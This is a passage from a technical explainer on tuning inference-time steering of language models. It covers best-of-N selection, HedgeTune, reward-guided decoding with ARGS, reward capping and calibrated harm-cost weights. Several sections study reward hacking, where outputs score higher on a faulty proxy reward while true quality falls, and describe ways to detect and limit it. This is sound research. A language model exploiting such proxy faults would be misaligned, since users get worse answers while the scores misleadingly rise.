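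HedgeTune needs true rewards for only one calibration set. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or from a reward model too slow for everyday use. In the example, a random sample of 20 answers has a 36% chance of including none from the faulty top 5%, and the calculation would then set the number of draws far too high. It would be safer to judge extra answers from the top of the proxy's range and reduce their weight in the average to compensate.

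### More than one peak

Solving for a zero slope is reliable only if the curve has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows at most one reversal for any bounded true reward, but that claim is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 50th and 60th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-N, average true reward rises from 0.105 at N = 1 to 0.120 at N = 2, falls to 0.050 at N = 9, rises to 0.251 at N = 138, and then falls towards zero.

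The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The conclusion still holds for best-of-N if true reward has a single peak as the percentile rises, as in the 95% example. True reward then crosses any given level at most twice, and averaging over the winner's percentile cannot add crossings.

In practice, the problem is easy to avoid by calculating the whole curve instead of finding one point where its slope is zero. This takes no further judging because the judged answers are already available. For soft best-of-N, Khalaf and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply and that simple estimates can be numerically unstable.

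### Two tests of hedging

In Khalaf and colleagues' first experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model's scores served as the true reward. To create a faulty proxy, they reversed the ranking of the best 5% to 20% of summaries. As N increased, true reward under best-of-N rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even when the fault affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen w achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

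The second experiment used proxies with faults that arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues trained reward models with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some cases, a quarter of the labels were wrong. They applied the proxies to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where true reward rose and then fell, choosing N or w well avoided the fall. Where the proxy disagreed with true reward from the start, the best weight was zero.

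Both experiments had plentiful true rewards, about ten million in the second. Someone who pays for human ratings would have a few hundred or a few thousand, so the estimated curve would be much noisier. Finding the exact peak matters little in the 95% example, where N = 3 and N = 5 both come within 0.01 of the best result. Overshooting is the more serious error, because too small an N at worst leaves true reward at the prior's 0.45, while N = 64 reduces it to 0.04.

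A single threshold is also a compromise between prompts. Suppose the reward model has the 5% fault on half of all prompts and is perfect on the rest. The best single N is 6, which gives an average true reward of 0.73. Using N = 4 on the faulty half and N = 64 on the other half would give 0.80, but that requires knowing which prompts have the fault.

### Limiting the reward, prompt by prompt

Guidance during generation has no comparable formula, so testing each weight requires generating new text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ran ARGS on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with weights from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared 300 of the ARGS answers with unguided ones. At the higher weights, the average reward rose, but ARGS won or tied fewer than 40% of the comparisons. This is reward hacking, unlike the decline in Khanov and colleagues' sweep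 of the same method.

Capping the reward at each token reduced the damage. With caps of 5 and 2, average rewards were lower, but GPT-4 preferred the answers more often than those from uncapped ARGS at high weights. With the cap of 2, there was no reward hacking at any weight tested. If rewards lie between 0 and B and the reward weight is w, a token can overtake a more probable one only if the gap in log-probability is less than w · B nats. This limit is loose when B is large. With w = 1 and B = 10, a token 22,000 times less likely than another can still overtake it.

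Wang and colleagues also ask which reward between 0 and B would serve the user best if the original reward measured quality correctly. They prove that, under the tilted distribution, the best choice gives B to answers whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold differs by prompt and equals the average original reward of the answers that result. To estimate it, the program draws a few answers from the prior, multiplies the weight of those above a trial threshold by exp(w · B), and adjusts the threshold until it matches the weighted average of the original rewards.

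For answers A, B and C with w = 1 and rewards limited to between 0 and 2, the threshold is 1.08, so only C gets the full reward. The average original reward is also 1.08, slightly above the 1.06 of ordinary tilting, but the KL divergence rises from 0.30 to 0.41 nats. Ordinary tilting with w = 1.03 would reach the same average reward at 0.32 nats. By definition, the tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence for its average reward, so no reshaping can improve on it by that measure. A two-level reward is best only when the limit is on how far the reward can favour one answer over another.

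The proof also assumes that the original reward is right. If C is the fabrication, the two-level reward lowers the average true reward to 0.18, compared with 0.38 for ordinary tilting at w = 1. The bound limits the harm from a wrong reward, but the method still favours the overrated answer as strongly as the bound allows.

Wang and colleagues replace the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. They tested it in six combinations of language model, prompts and decoding method, using the weight that had worked best for each method without shaping. The average original reward rose by 0.10 to 0.32 points. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones in 67% of comparisons on average. Ties count as successes, so the break-even point is above 50%. If 30% of comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, the rate would be 65%.

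The gain also depended on which reward model scored the answers. When Skywork-Qwen guided ARGS and UltraRM scored the answers, shaping improved the score by only 0.06 points. These two models disagreed on 40% of answer pairs and chose the same best answer out of ten for only 20% of prompts. For UltraRM and Skywork-Llama, which disagreed on 31% of pairs, the gain was 0.31 points with controlled decoding. The choice of weight can therefore depend on which reward model is used for scoring.

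The method still needs tuning. Wang and colleagues had to sweep w and check for reward hacking, and they added two settings, the bound and the steepness of the curve. Moderate changes to these settings had little effect on performance, but with a high bound, the average reward fell if the curve was too steep.

### Setting the price of harm

A second reward adds another weight. A developer may want helpful answers that are also safe, and so subtract a cost c for harmful content:

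r(x, y) − κ · c(x, y)

Here κ is the weight on harm, which is scored as a cost. Chittepu and colleagues choose κ by setting a limit on the average cost instead of trying values by hand. They use 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each from the prior, and score every answer for reward r and cost c. For a trial κ, the program weights each answer in proportion to exp(w · (r − κ · c)) and calculates the average cost. It raises κ if the average is above the limit and lowers κ if it is below.

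This search cannot get stuck, because under the tilted distribution the average cost falls as κ rises, at a rate of w times the variance of the cost. Every trial also reuses the same answers. The table gives the results for best-of-20 with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, where a lower cost means less harmful text:

| Limit on average cost | κ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
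| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None is high enough | – |

The required κ rises steeply as the limit approaches the safest result that selection from the prior can achieve. A developer choosing κ by hand would have no obvious reason to try 17. The table also shows when a limit is too strict for the model, which a fixed penalty would not show.

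Chittepu and colleagues treat κ as exact for methods that choose among finished answers and as a rule of thumb for token-by-token guidance. But the calculation strictly describes the tilted distribution, which best-of-20 only approximates. That approximation may be why the average cost was usually about 0.13 below the limit.

They also prove that the estimate of κ improves with more prompts and more answers per prompt, but the guarantee is very loose. Even with rewards and costs between −1 and 1, w = 1 and κ at most 2, bringing one of its error terms down to 0.1 would take about 700 billion answers per prompt. The measured costs are much better evidence that 20 answers were enough here.

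The limit applies to the cost model's score, which is a proxy for harm. When separate reward and cost models scored the outputs, best-of-N with the calibrated κ still offered the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the decode-time methods, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with κ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Outputs can also meet a limit on the average score and still include rare but severe failures. The method sets only κ, so someone still has to choose w.

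### An order of steps

These results suggest the following order for tuning a steered model. Experiments on steering support some of the steps, and others are based on the analogy with speech and translation.

1. **Normalise the reward for each prompt.** Convert it to a percentile among answers from the prior, or at least put a bound on it. Balashankar and colleagues' experiments support percentiles, though in training, not decoding. Choose w only after this step, because normalising changes its units. When Wang and colleagues kept the old weight and divided rewards by their standard deviation, ARGS lost most of its gain in one test, with an average reward of 0.37 instead of 1.87.

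2. **Sweep the weight and the length correction together.** Start from w = 0 and increase w by a constant factor, with several length penalties at each value. This step rests on analogy. In McDermott and colleagues' grids the best λ depended on γ, and the formulas suggest the same for w, but none of the steering experiments described here tested it.

3. **Vary the search budget separately.** Try several values of N, or several numbers of candidates per token, at the most promising weights. For best-of-N, this rests on direct evidence that more draws can lower true reward. For beam searches guided by a reward, it rests mainly on experience in translation. One pool of judged answers can serve for every N and every w when the program selects finished answers, but large values stretch it thin. At N = 16, a pool of 100 answers gives about as much information as 12 fresh outputs.

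4. **Score a sample with an independent judge.** Wang and colleagues' ARGS sweep is direct evidence that the steering reward can keep rising while answers get worse. The case for a judge from a different family comes mostly from translation. With 300 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost six points, which is enough to detect serious reward hacking but not to separate neighbouring weights. If several settings score about the same, the smaller weight is safer. The winning setting also needs a check on new prompts, since the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

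5. **Retune when the model, the reward or the prompts change.** The evidence from speech is strong. The best λ fell as McDermott and colleagues' recogniser learned more, and a weight tuned on phone calls made meeting transcripts worse. In steering, ARGS needed a much smaller weight in Xu and colleagues' tests, which used a different reward model. For a change of prompts alone, the step rests on analogy, although Chittepu and colleagues warn of the same problem. They suggest repeating the calibration on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values of κ that result.
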